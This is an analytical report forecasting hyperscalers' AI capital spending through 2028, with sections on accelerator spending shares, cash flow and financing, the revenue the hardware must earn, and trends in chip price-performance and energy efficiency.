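The analysts' consensus was $485 billion in January, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web. Within weeks, the companies' own plans totaled at least $640 billion. If the two figures cover the same companies, the first round of guidance removed over 60% of the analysts' error. The companies then raised their plans in steps. For example, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's plan rose from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July.

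The table leaves Microsoft out of the early-2026 row because its figure there was Fitzgerald's estimate. The other three companies' plans had also been too low a year earlier. At the start of 2025 they planned to spend about $240 billion in total, but they spent about $290 billion, 1.2 times as much.

A company's spending forecast for a single quarter can be too low or too high. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft expected to spend $30 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and spent $34.9 billion. Zacks noted that Microsoft also dropped its forecast that spending growth would slow that fiscal year. A year later, Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion.

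Multiplying this year's forecasts by 1.4 or 1.5 would raise them too much. Analysts in 2025 went wrong mainly by expecting growth to fall sharply, from 66% that year to around 20%. The current forecasts are for a milder slowdown, to 37% according to Fitzgerald and 60% according to TrendForce, so there is less to correct. The midpoint of these forecasts for the four companies is about $1.08 trillion. If growth stays at 76%, the total will be about $1.28 trillion. Halfway between the two is roughly $1.2 trillion, or 10% above the midpoint of the outside forecasts.

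This 10% correction would have made the forecast worse in the last downturn. In October 2022 Meta planned to spend $34–39 billion in 2023, but it cut the plan several times and spent about $28 billion. The midpoint of the original plan was 30% too high, and adding 10% would have made it 43% too high. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment also fell, from about $64 billion in 2022 to $53 billion in 2023. Investors were demanding cost cuts at the time, and a forecaster could not have predicted the change from previous years' forecast errors.

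Whether companies could cut as quickly now depends on what they are buying. On Microsoft's July call, Hood argued that the company could cut quickly because processors have short lead times and are now the largest part of its capex: "if the demand environment changes, you just slow down." Buildings already under way are slower to stop, but Microsoft can delay filling them. Alphabet has less room to cut because around $200 billion of its purchases fall due within a year. Companies would therefore probably cut chips before buildings, and accelerator spending would fall faster than total capex.

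A reasonable range for the four companies in 2027 is $0.8 to 1.5 trillion, with a central forecast of $1.2 trillion. The lower end applies Meta's 2023 error to the $1.08 trillion midpoint, and the upper end applies the smaller of the analysts' errors for 2026. This range is a judgment based on two booms and one downturn, too few to support a precise probability. When the companies publish dollar plans for 2027 early in the year, the forecaster can switch to those plans plus 10–20%, and from July can use the plans without adjustment.

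There are no company totals for 2028. Standard and Poor's expects that capex growth may slow that year as AI revenue picks up, so a forecaster can apply a lower growth rate to the 2027 figure, but the range has to widen considerably. Two errors of 30% would typically combine to about 45% if they were independent, and would reach 69% if they were in the same direction, as the errors in 2025 and 2026 were.

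### From capex to accelerator spending

Alphabet gives the clearest public split of its capex. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Nearly all of its $51.4 billion in capex was technical infrastructure, so servers and networking equipment cost up to $33 billion.

Accelerators are only part of that 65%, which also covers ordinary processors, storage and cabling. A complete eight-GPU server is estimated to cost 38% more than its GPUs, so the GPUs make up 72% of the server's price. If Alphabet bought only such servers, accelerators would be 47% of its technical infrastructure spending (0.65 × 0.72), so 47% is an upper limit.

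Actual purchases suggest a lower share. If the five hyperscalers' share of 2025's $196 billion of accelerator spending matched their 71% share of computing power, they spent about $139 billion, or around 30% of their capex. This estimate may be slightly high, because Google pays less for each unit of computing power than Nvidia's customers do.

Sₜ has to cover every buyer, so the most direct method is to compare worldwide accelerator spending with the capex of the four largest spenders. Epoch AI estimates that accelerator spending was about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. The four companies' capex was about $250 billion in 2024 and $415 billion in 2025, so the ratio of accelerator spending to capex was 0.48 and then 0.47. If the ratio stays at 0.47, capex of $730 billion in 2026 would imply about $340 billion of accelerator spending, and capex of $1.2 trillion in 2027 would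 imply about $560 billion.

The ratio has held for two years but may not stay constant. It will rise if other buyers grow faster than the four, as TrendForce's figures suggest they are. It will fall if a larger share of each server's cost goes to memory and ordinary processors. In April, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices. That $25 billion buys no additional computing power. Where higher component prices raise the price of an accelerator, the forecaster should count the increase only once, either by lowering price-performance or by deducting it from spending.

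Much of the recent rise in the short-lived share of Microsoft's capex may come from its new lease accounting rather than from a shift toward chips. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about 75% of capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), which interprets the increase as a sign that Microsoft is prioritizing equipment that earns revenue quickly. In the second quarter, about $27 billion of the $41 billion in capex, or two-thirds, was short-lived. Without that quarter's $5.6 billion of finance leases, the short-lived share would already have been 77%. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) notes that higher memory and storage costs also count as short-lived spending.

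A range of 0.40 to 0.55 for the ratio covers these possibilities. Combined with the uncertainty in capex, it puts worldwide accelerator spending in 2027 at roughly $370 billion to $740 billion. Most of that uncertainty comes from capex, so following the companies' plans improves the forecast more than refining the chip share does.

### Checking the result against chip suppliers

Nvidia's and Broadcom's sales are a separate measure of the same purchases. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If these were all TPUv7s, about 870,000 chips would have cost about $11 billion at $12,500 each, or $7 billion at the lowest outside price estimate of $8,000. At these prices, TPUs would account for between a fifth and a third of Alphabet's spending on servers and networks, which leaves room for its Nvidia chips and ordinary servers.

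The comparison is less exact than it appears because Alphabet now sells TPU systems to other companies. Chips it intends to sell are recorded as inventory, not capex. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. A forecaster who counted all of Broadcom's TPU sales as Alphabet's capex would overstate what Alphabet spends on its own data centers, although the chips it sells to others still belong in the worldwide total.

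Nvidia's compute revenue can be estimated from its ratio to the four companies' capex. In the fiscal year to January 2025 this revenue was $102.2 billion, about 41% of what the four spent in 2024. It includes sales to many other buyers, so 41% is not the share of hyperscaler capex that goes to Nvidia. At the same ratio, capex of $1.2 trillion in 2027 would correspond to about $490 billion of compute revenue, or an average of just over $120 billion a quarter.

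Nvidia normally gives a revenue outlook for only one quarter ahead, so the test has to be quarterly. Sales well below the required path could mean that the capex forecast is too high, or that Google's and Amazon's own chips are taking a larger share. For Google, Broadcom's outlook helps distinguish between these explanations. If Nvidia and Broadcom both expect lower sales, the capex forecast is more likely to be too high. Sales above the path would suggest that the four companies will raise their guidance again or that other buyers are growing faster.

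## Testing whether spending growth can be paid for

Company guidance is of little use beyond 2027, and analysts' longer forecasts go out of date quickly. Fortune (2025) reported a December forecast that the five hyperscalers' capex would reach $632 billion in 2029. Four of them now plan to spend more than that in 2026. Standard and Poor's expected $1 trillion by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, but in August it forecast more than $1.3 trillion in 2027.

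For 2028 and later, a forecaster can instead estimate what the companies could afford. The forecaster compares capex with the cash the companies' businesses generate, estimates how much of any shortfall investors will cover, and checks whether the hardware can earn enough to repay those investors.

### Free cash flow

Free cash flow, the operating cash left after cash capex, pays for dividends, share buybacks and debt repayment. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the 70% growth trend in the five hyperscalers' capex with their operating cash flow, which was growing about 23% a year. The two trends would cross around the third quarter of 2026, when combined free cash flow would reach zero.

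The third-quarter results bear this out.

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About −$33bn | −$35bn | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9bn | −$34bn | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | −$2bn | −$13bn | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | About +$19bn | −$7bn | Q3 2028 |
| Total | About −$26bn | −$88bn | |

Meta's figures come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The Amazon and Microsoft figures are estimates from twelve-month totals. Amazon had a free cash outflow of $7.6 billion in the year to June and $42.4 billion in the year to September, so its third quarter was $34.8 billion worse than a year earlier, when it roughly broke even. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $150.6 billion for the twelve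 months to June. Subtracting the other three companies' share of that fall leaves about $7 billion for Microsoft.

Adding Oracle, which is missing from the table, would lower the total further. Its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web.

Some of the shortfall is temporary. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and built up an inventory of TPU systems to sell. Rijo calculates that changes in such short-term items cost Alphabet $21.2 billion more than they had a year earlier. Without them, Alphabet would have had about $12 billion of free cash flow, and the four companies' combined shortfall would have been about $5 billion. Epoch AI also warns that operating cash flow is seasonal, and that adjusting for this delays the point when capital spending exceeds it by about a quarter.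 Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so combined free cash flow could turn positive again for a while.

The combined figure also understates how much outside money the companies need, because it counts Microsoft's surplus against the shortfalls at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which totaled about $45 billion.

Extending Epoch AI's two trends, 70% annual growth in capex and 23% in operating cash flow, shows why capex cannot keep growing this fast for long. The ratio of capex to operating cash flow would rise 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38). If the two were equal in late 2026, at about $700 billion a year, outside money would have to cover 28% of capex a year later, 48% after two years and 62% after three. The shortfall in the third year would be roughly $2 trillion.

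### Bonds, shares, leases and joint ventures

Bonds have supplied most of the outside money so far. The five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Other counts for 2025 are lower. The DESK gives $70 billion, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts bond issuance above $100 billion. All three show a steep rise. According to FactSet (2026), a financial data company, the yearly increase in debt was equal to 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026.

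Lenders have begun to charge more. Advisor Perspectives says insurance against default on the companies' bonds now costs more than it did. FactSet reports that investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on sale in a recent $25 billion Amazon bond issue, compared with 3.2 times in its March issue.

Companies have also started selling shares again. In June, Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion, of which $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex. Most of the other $40 billion was to cover taxes on employees' share awards. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, over four times its cash shortfall, and bought back no shares. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

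In leases and joint ventures such as Meta's in Louisiana and Texas, outside investors pay most of the construction cost. These investors are usually private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Such deals reduce the cash a company needs today but add fixed payments for years. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease-related commitments that do not yet appear as liabilities. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for fiscal 2027.

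Forecasts of financing have gone out of date as quickly as forecasts of capex. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025) projected that $1.4 trillion of hyperscalers' cash flow and $1.5 trillion of outside financing would fund data center spending in 2025–2028. Of the outside financing, $800 billion would come from private credit and only $200 billion from corporate debt. By Advisor Perspectives' count, the five hyperscalers issued about $336 billion of debt in the first eighteen months of that period alone.

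### How much more they could borrow

The shortfall in 2027 depends mainly on capex. Fortune's forecast put the five companies' operating cash flow at $577 billion in 2025, and the Reuters analysis that The Next Web describes projects a rise of about $340 billion by 2027. Adding these figures gives roughly $0.9 trillion. If the four largest companies spend $1.2 trillion, the shortfall is about $300 billion, or 25% of capex, before counting Oracle's capex, dividends and buybacks. If they spend $0.8 trillion, there is no combined shortfall.

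The companies could probably borrow $300 billion, which is less than they would raise in a year at the pace of early 2026, although some new bonds only replace old ones. FactSet says rating agencies typically consider downgrades when a large hyperscaler's net debt reaches 1.0 to 1.5 times its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), and that the four largest are well below this. Excluding Meta's legal settlement, their operating income in the third quarter was about $138 billion, or $550 billion a year at that rate. Two years of $300 billion shortfalls would add debt equal to 1.1 times that yearly income, and a smaller multiple of EBITDA. Borrowing could therefore support the central forecast through 2028, but not several more years of 70% growth.

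Oracle has much less room to fund more spending. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026 and plans to raise another $40 billion in fiscal 2027. In July, Standard and Poor's cut its credit rating to one notch above speculative grade, citing rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers.

The need for outside money will probably last. ChannelWise reports that Standard and Poor's expects free operating cash flow to be negative at all six hyperscalers it covers in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft has so far done better than this forecast, but analysts' estimates for the group also point to weaker free cash flow. Slok (2026) observed in *Consensus Just Revised Up Capex for Hyperscalers* that analysts raised their estimates of operating cash flow in July but raised their capex estimates by more.

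### The revenue the hardware has to earn

Investors will keep covering the shortfall only if they expect the hardware to pay for itself. Suppose each dollar of hardware earns the same margin m every year for L years, where margin means revenue minus the cash cost of running the hardware. Investors who require a return of r a year break even when the discounted margins add up to the dollar they spent:

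m ÷ (1 + r) + m ÷ (1 + r)² + … + m ÷ (1 + r)ᴸ = 1

Solving for m gives

m = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

At a required return of 10%, m is 0.26 for a five-year life and 0.40 for a three-year life. The life affects m much more than the return does, since m is still 0.24 at 7% over five years.

If servers and networking equipment make up 65% of the four companies' $730 billion in spending in 2026, as they do at Alphabet, the companies will spend about $475 billion on this hardware. The hardware would have to earn about $125 billion a year for five years, or $191 billion a year for three. The remaining $255 billion would go mostly to buildings, which would have to earn only about $30 billion a year if they last 20 years.

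These margins have to come from new revenue, because existing revenue already covers the cost of earlier hardware. Revenue growth at the three largest cloud providers is the best public measure of this new revenue.

| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Increase at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AWS | $46bn | 39% | $52bn |
| Microsoft's Azure | $33bn | 48% | $43bn |
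| Google Cloud | $31bn | About 100% | $62bn |
| Total | $110bn | 55% | $157bn |

The Azure figure comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and the Google figure from Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Google's growth includes one-time revenue from selling TPU systems, which its own data centers don't generate.

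Estimating margin from revenue requires an assumption about running costs. AWS's operating income rose by $6.4 billion on $13 billion of extra revenue, or 49 cents per extra dollar after depreciation. Its cash margin, measured before depreciation, must be higher, so 60% is a reasonable working figure.

The 2025 hardware passes this test if it lasts five years. In that case, the year's $415 billion of capex requires about $88 billion of margin a year, buildings included, and therefore about $147 billion of revenue. The cloud businesses added $157 billion of revenue. If the hardware lasts only three years, the required revenue rises to about $209 billion, which the companies reach only if all of the $52 billion annual increase in Meta's advertising revenue counts as a return on AI hardware.

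The 2026 hardware requires a larger increase in revenue, about $260 billion if it lasts five years (59% growth for the three clouds) or $370 billion if it lasts three (84% growth). Meta's advertising and Google's own products will supply part of this, but cloud growth still has to stay close to its current rate to justify hardware the companies have already ordered, and faster growth in capex would raise the requirement again.

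AI developers' sales are another way to check whether spending can be paid for, but adding them to cloud revenue would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of what they earn to cloud providers. An older Monitor Daily report on Standard and Poor's views put OpenAI's revenue in the tens of billions of dollars and said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at $100 billion in 2027. Even that would be well below the $260 billion needed for the 2026 hardware. Anthropic would have to supply much of the difference, along with businesses that use AI in their own products. FactSet expects both developers to sell shares to the public, Anthropic first. Their audited accounts would show how much of their computing bill is paid with money from customers and how much with money from investors.

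A cruder version of the revenue test makes the shortfall look larger. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach calculates that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capex. He also cites an estimate by David Cahn of Sequoia, an investment firm, that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year and earns $50–100 billion. Annual revenue doesn't need to reach 100% of capex, because hardware can repay its cost over several years. With a five-year life and a 60% cash margin, annual revenue needs to be about 44% of the cost of the hardware, so 15% would still be only a third of what is needed.

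### The case for and against more demand

Customers have already ordered far more than cloud companies can deliver right away. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come, up 73% in a year. That is almost two years of the company's total sales. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking new AI capacity almost as fast as the company installed it. Alphabet also said in July that its supply was constrained, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*.

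The reliability of a backlog depends on whether the customers can pay. FactSet finds that the hyperscalers depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Oracle took on its long leases largely to serve OpenAI. If one of these developers could not pay, its supplier could rent the chips to someone else while computing power is scarce. But the developer's failure would free up a lot of capacity, so rents would probably fall just as the supplier needed new customers.

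Jassy also expects AWS to become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. From its current annualized revenue of $184 billion, that would require growth of 40% a year over five years or 18% over ten. AWS projects growth of over 40% for 2027 and 2028, which supports current spending more clearly than further increases. AWS's third-quarter capex of $51.1 billion exceeded its revenue. If AWS divides capex between hardware and buildings as Alphabet does, and the hardware lasts five years, a year of spending at that rate needs about $72 billion of extra revenue. Growth of 40% would supply $74 billion. AWS's capex doubled over the past year, and 40% revenue growth could not justify another doubling.

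Critics also point to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Monitor Daily describes such links between OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and warns that they could create artificial demand. Such investments also inflate reported profits. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that paper gains on Anthropic and SpaceX made up 69% of Alphabet's $112 billion profit that quarter.

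Paper gains don't add to operating cash flow, so the cash test leaves them out. The test does count payments a supplier receives from customers it has funded, so sales to other customers are better evidence of demand. Amazon says Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year earlier. It does not give the dollar amount, so the growth may have started from a small base.

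Dubach argues that the cost of running a model of given ability is falling so fast that existing chips could lose their value early. So far, though, cheaper AI has led customers to use much more of it. Bedrock handled nearly 17 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) as a year earlier. If spending by all its customers grew about as fast as spending by the Fortune 500, total revenue rose sevenfold even though revenue per token fell by almost 60%.

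The owner of an old chip can still earn less from it each year if newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If the margin falls 20% a year, hardware with a five-year life has to earn 38 cents in its first year per dollar of purchase price, compared with 26 cents if the margin stays constant. For the 2026 hardware, this raises the required first-year margin from $125 billion to $179 billion.

### Two earlier booms

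Investment can crash even while use is growing strongly, as it did after the US telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. New carriers borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent them money to buy equipment. Internet traffic kept growing quickly, but capacity grew faster and prices collapsed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry's capex fell by roughly half between 2000 and 2003.

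Today's largest spenders are in much better financial shape than the carriers of 2000. In November 2025, UBS's *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* estimated that 80–90% of planned capex still came from operating cash flow and argued that loans from suppliers were far smaller than in the dot-com years. That estimate still roughly holds for the four companies combined, whose third-quarter shortfall was about 13% of capex, but no longer for Amazon, whose operating cash flow covered only a little over half of its capex. Oracle and the smaller cloud companies that depend on debt look more like the carriers.

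Spending can keep rising after investors lose confidence, as it did in the British railway boom of the 1840s. Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending rose until 1847 because companies had already started lines and shareholders still owed installments on their shares. Alphabet's purchase commitments could have a similar effect in 2027, so a fall in share prices is a poor guide to which year capex will drop.

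### A growth rate for 2028

These tests can replace guidance with a simple rule. If outside money pays for a share e of capex, then

capex = operating cash flow ÷ (1 − e)

If e stays constant, capex grows only as fast as operating cash flow. For capex to grow faster, investors must cover a larger share of it every year. The table starts from $1.2 trillion of capex in 2027, with e at 25%, and assumes that operating cash flow grows 23% in 2028.

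| Share of 2028 capex paid with outside money | Capex growth in 2028 | Four-company capex |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | $1.2tn |
| 25% | 23% | $1.5tn |
| 40% | 54% | $1.8tn |

The middle row is a sensible central forecast. The bottom row looks less likely under the revenue test, because its 54% capex growth would follow a year in which revenue already had to grow by nearly 60%. Growth in operating cash flow is also uncertain. It was 29% at Amazon in the year to September but only 13% at Alphabet over the first nine months of 2026. At 13% growth, the middle row's forecast would fall to about $1.4 trillion.

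None of the rows accounts for an agreement among AI labs to slow development. Fitzgerald makes an exception for such "pacing" in his trillion-dollar forecast for 2027. An agreement that limited training would reduce the labs' need for new chips, though customers would still want computing power to run existing models. Cloud companies would keep paying for leases they had signed and equipment they had ordered, so most of the effect on capex would come a year or more later. Past cash flows and revenues can't be used to estimate how likely such an agreement is, so a forecaster should model it as a separate scenario with flat or falling capex.

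## Projecting how much computing a dollar and a watt will buy

The next term in the forecast after spending is price-performance, Pₜ. Price-performance and energy efficiency have both risen for many years, but in steps as new chips arrive. The size of each step depends on which kind of performance the forecaster measures.

### Epoch AI's measure of price-performance

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that price-performance grows 49% a year is a trend fitted to quarterly averages. For each quarter, the researchers divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the amount buyers paid for them:

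Price-performance = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The calculations cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. A chip's performance is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed, which leaves this measure of performance unchanged.

Dividing total performance by total spending gives an average that weights each chip by the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but it accounted for only 3% of spending, so it barely changed the average.

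Prices are the weakest input. The study uses a single price for most chips across all quarters, so it misses later discounts. The exception is the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The study prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, so the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

### Why a smooth trend misleads over one or two years

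Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's quarterly data, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar | Same, with the GB300 at its 8-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
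| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 | 1.91 |

A one-year forecast that assumed 49% growth would have been 32% too high if made in the second quarter of 2023 and 26% too low if made in the second quarter of 2024. Two-year forecasts would have been only slightly more accurate. One made in early 2023 would have been 27% too high, and one made in late 2023 would have been 15% too low.

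By the end of 2025, nearly all of the gain from switching to Blackwell had been realized. Price-performance rose only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters, and it was unlikely to rise quickly again until Rubin went on sale in the second half of 2026.

The last column puts the GB300 on the same 8-bit basis as H100-equivalents. Changing only the GB300's figure lowers the fitted trend from 49% to about 40% a year. The 40% rate is better for long-run projections in H100-equivalents. On the 8-bit basis, an H100-equivalent cost about $13,600 at the end of 2025.

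### The earlier estimate of 37%

Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly improvement in performance per dollar have risen over time, which makes progress seem to be speeding up. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the lowest estimate. A later one was 37% a year, and the current one is 49%.

Most of the difference between 37% and 49% probably comes from the method. Epoch AI previously looked at leading GPUs at their release dates. It priced each GPU at one-eighth of a complete eight-GPU server and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The new study uses the price of the chip alone and adjusts for inflation with a consumer price index. A new chip also affects its average only as buyers switch to that chip.

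A longer comparison supports this reading. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. The chip-only rate was therefore high before the recent boom, and the gap between the two estimates is only weak evidence that improvement has sped up.

### Where the gains come from

The B200 does 1.78 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H100. It does 2.53 times as much arithmetic overall and costs about $37,000, which is 1.42 times the H100's 2025 price (2.53 ÷ 1.42 = 1.78). The H100 has one large piece of silicon, called a die, and the B200 has two dies of about the same size, so each B200 die does about 1.27 times as much arithmetic as the H100's.

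Nvidia charged only 1.42 times as much for two dies as for one, which lowered the price per die by 29%. This contributed more to the gain than the improvement in each die did. Doubling the silicon does not help a buyer by itself, because two H100s also provide twice the silicon at twice the price.

Each source of improvement has different room to continue.

**Transistors.** Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units on a die. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, driven by rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialized for AI. Gains from transistors can continue, but more slowly than before, because manufacturers are now working at close to the scale of individual atoms and some parts of a chip have almost stopped shrinking. The memory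 cells in TSMC's 3-nanometer process, for example, are about the same size as those in its 5-nanometer process. Rubin still has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell.

**Chip area.** Lithography machines can expose only about 858 square millimeters at once, and each die in the B200 is already around 800. Designers can add area only by joining more dies, which raises cost and power use.

Epoch AI finds that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, and that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for about a factor of two of that gain. The newest chips use 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number could take only four. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further", so forecasters should not assume that smaller number formats will keep increasing computation per dollar.

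**Packaging and memory.** Advanced packaging, which joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, can keep increasing the silicon and memory in each chip, but it is expensive. Memory bandwidth also tends to grow more slowly than computing performance. An older Epoch AI study, copied on the Longterm Wiki, found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years while performance doubled every 2.3. Rubin narrowed that gap, with 2.4 times Blackwell's bandwidth.

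### How far margins could move the trend

AI chips sell for much more than they cost to make, so prices could fall a long way before reaching manufacturing cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that memory costs $2,900 per chip, packaging $1,100, the logic dies $900 and losses from faulty packaging about $1,000. Power delivery, assembly and testing make up the rest. Eliminating the entire cost of the logic dies would save only about 2% of the selling price.

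The estimate covers only the chip module. Epoch AI explains that it leaves out research, software and networking, and that Nvidia sells most Blackwells inside larger systems that probably earn lower margins. The table shows what the B200's price would be at different gross margins (the share of the price left after production costs) if production still cost $6,400.

| Gross margin | Price | Computing power per dollar, compared with today | Equivalent years of growth at 40% |
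|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | $53,300 | 0.7× | −1.1 |
| 83% (today) | $37,000 | 1.0× | 0 |
| 75% | $25,600 | 1.4× | 1.1 |
| 60% | $16,000 | 2.3× | 2.5 |
| 50% | $12,800 | 2.9× | 3.2 |

If Nvidia's margin fell to 60%, computing power per dollar would rise as much as it does in two and a half years of normal progress, even without any engineering improvement. Small changes in the margin matter because it is so high. Raising it five percentage points, to 88%, would cut computing power per dollar by about 30%.

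The margin has been stable so far. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. If production costs were unchanged, that increase would mean prices about 6% higher. A forecaster can therefore assume a stable margin for next year, but should treat a large fall within five years as a serious possibility.

### Whether demand sustains the trend

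One argument is that demand sustains progress by funding research. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in the year to October 2026. Strong sales also support a fast release schedule. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) described an "annual product cadence", and the company now says its roadmap is on track.

However, yearly releases do not produce equal yearly gains. The GB200 reached buyers in volume in late 2024, the GB300 in mid-2025 and Rubin in the third quarter of 2026. The GB300 was faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit arithmetic, and it cost more. Its price-performance was worse than the GB200's on the measure used for H100-equivalents.

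The best test of how demand affects price-performance in the short run is 2023. Accelerator spending quadrupled between the first and fourth quarters, yet price-performance barely changed, because Nvidia had no new generation to sell and little reason to discount the H100. Higher spending can fund a better chip, but designing and manufacturing one takes years, and in the meantime buyers compete for the existing chips.

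High demand also raises component prices. According to PC Gamer, Morgan Stanley estimates that the memory in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs cloud companies $2.0 million, 435% more than the memory in a GB300 rack. The increase of about $1.6 million comes partly from additional memory and partly from the memory shortage, and it makes up over 40% of the rise in the whole rack's estimated price. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year ending in January 2028.

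Custom chips let buyers avoid Nvidia's margin. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of the H100's peak performance. That is roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent. At Epoch AI's prices, moving a tenth of all accelerator spending from GB300s to Google's TPUv7s would have raised average price-performance by about 11% in late 2025.

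Customers who rent these chips receive only part of the benefit. Epoch AI's figures give the Trainium2 88% more peak performance per dollar than the GB300. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* quotes Amazon's claim of about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs. The difference could be Amazon's margin, or the Trainium2 may deliver less of its peak in practice. A forecast of computing power owned should use Amazon's purchase cost, while a forecast of what customers can afford should start from the rental price.

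Cheaper chips can also change how much buyers spend. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If buyers need a fixed amount of computing, cheaper chips reduce spending. If buyers respond to lower prices by using more computing, spending stays about the same and buys more of it. The paper's baseline is closer to this second case, which current shortages support. If buyers' needs are fixed, however, multiplying an unchanged spending forecast by a higher price-performance forecast would overstate growth in computing power.

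Demand helps sustain the trend, but progress does not require demand to keep growing. Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in its latest quarter, or 8% of revenue. Even if revenue halved, the company could pay for the same research several times over. Weaker demand would also push margins and memory prices down, so price-performance could rise for a few years during a slump. Progress could slow later if chip and memory manufacturers respond by delaying new factories. A low-spending scenario should therefore assume lower chip prices at first and slower engineering progress afterward.

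### Energy efficiency

The most common estimate is that energy efficiency grows 40% a year. It comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which found that leading chips had doubled their efficiency every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. Its example supports the lower rate, since the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32% more each year. About 30% is a more cautious long-run assumption.

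Many of the same improvements raise both price-performance and energy efficiency. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, shorter number formats use fewer bits, and better packaging shortens the distance data travels. As with price-performance, further changes to number formats can add little to energy efficiency. Profit margins don't affect energy efficiency, so a price cut would raise computing power per dollar but not per watt.

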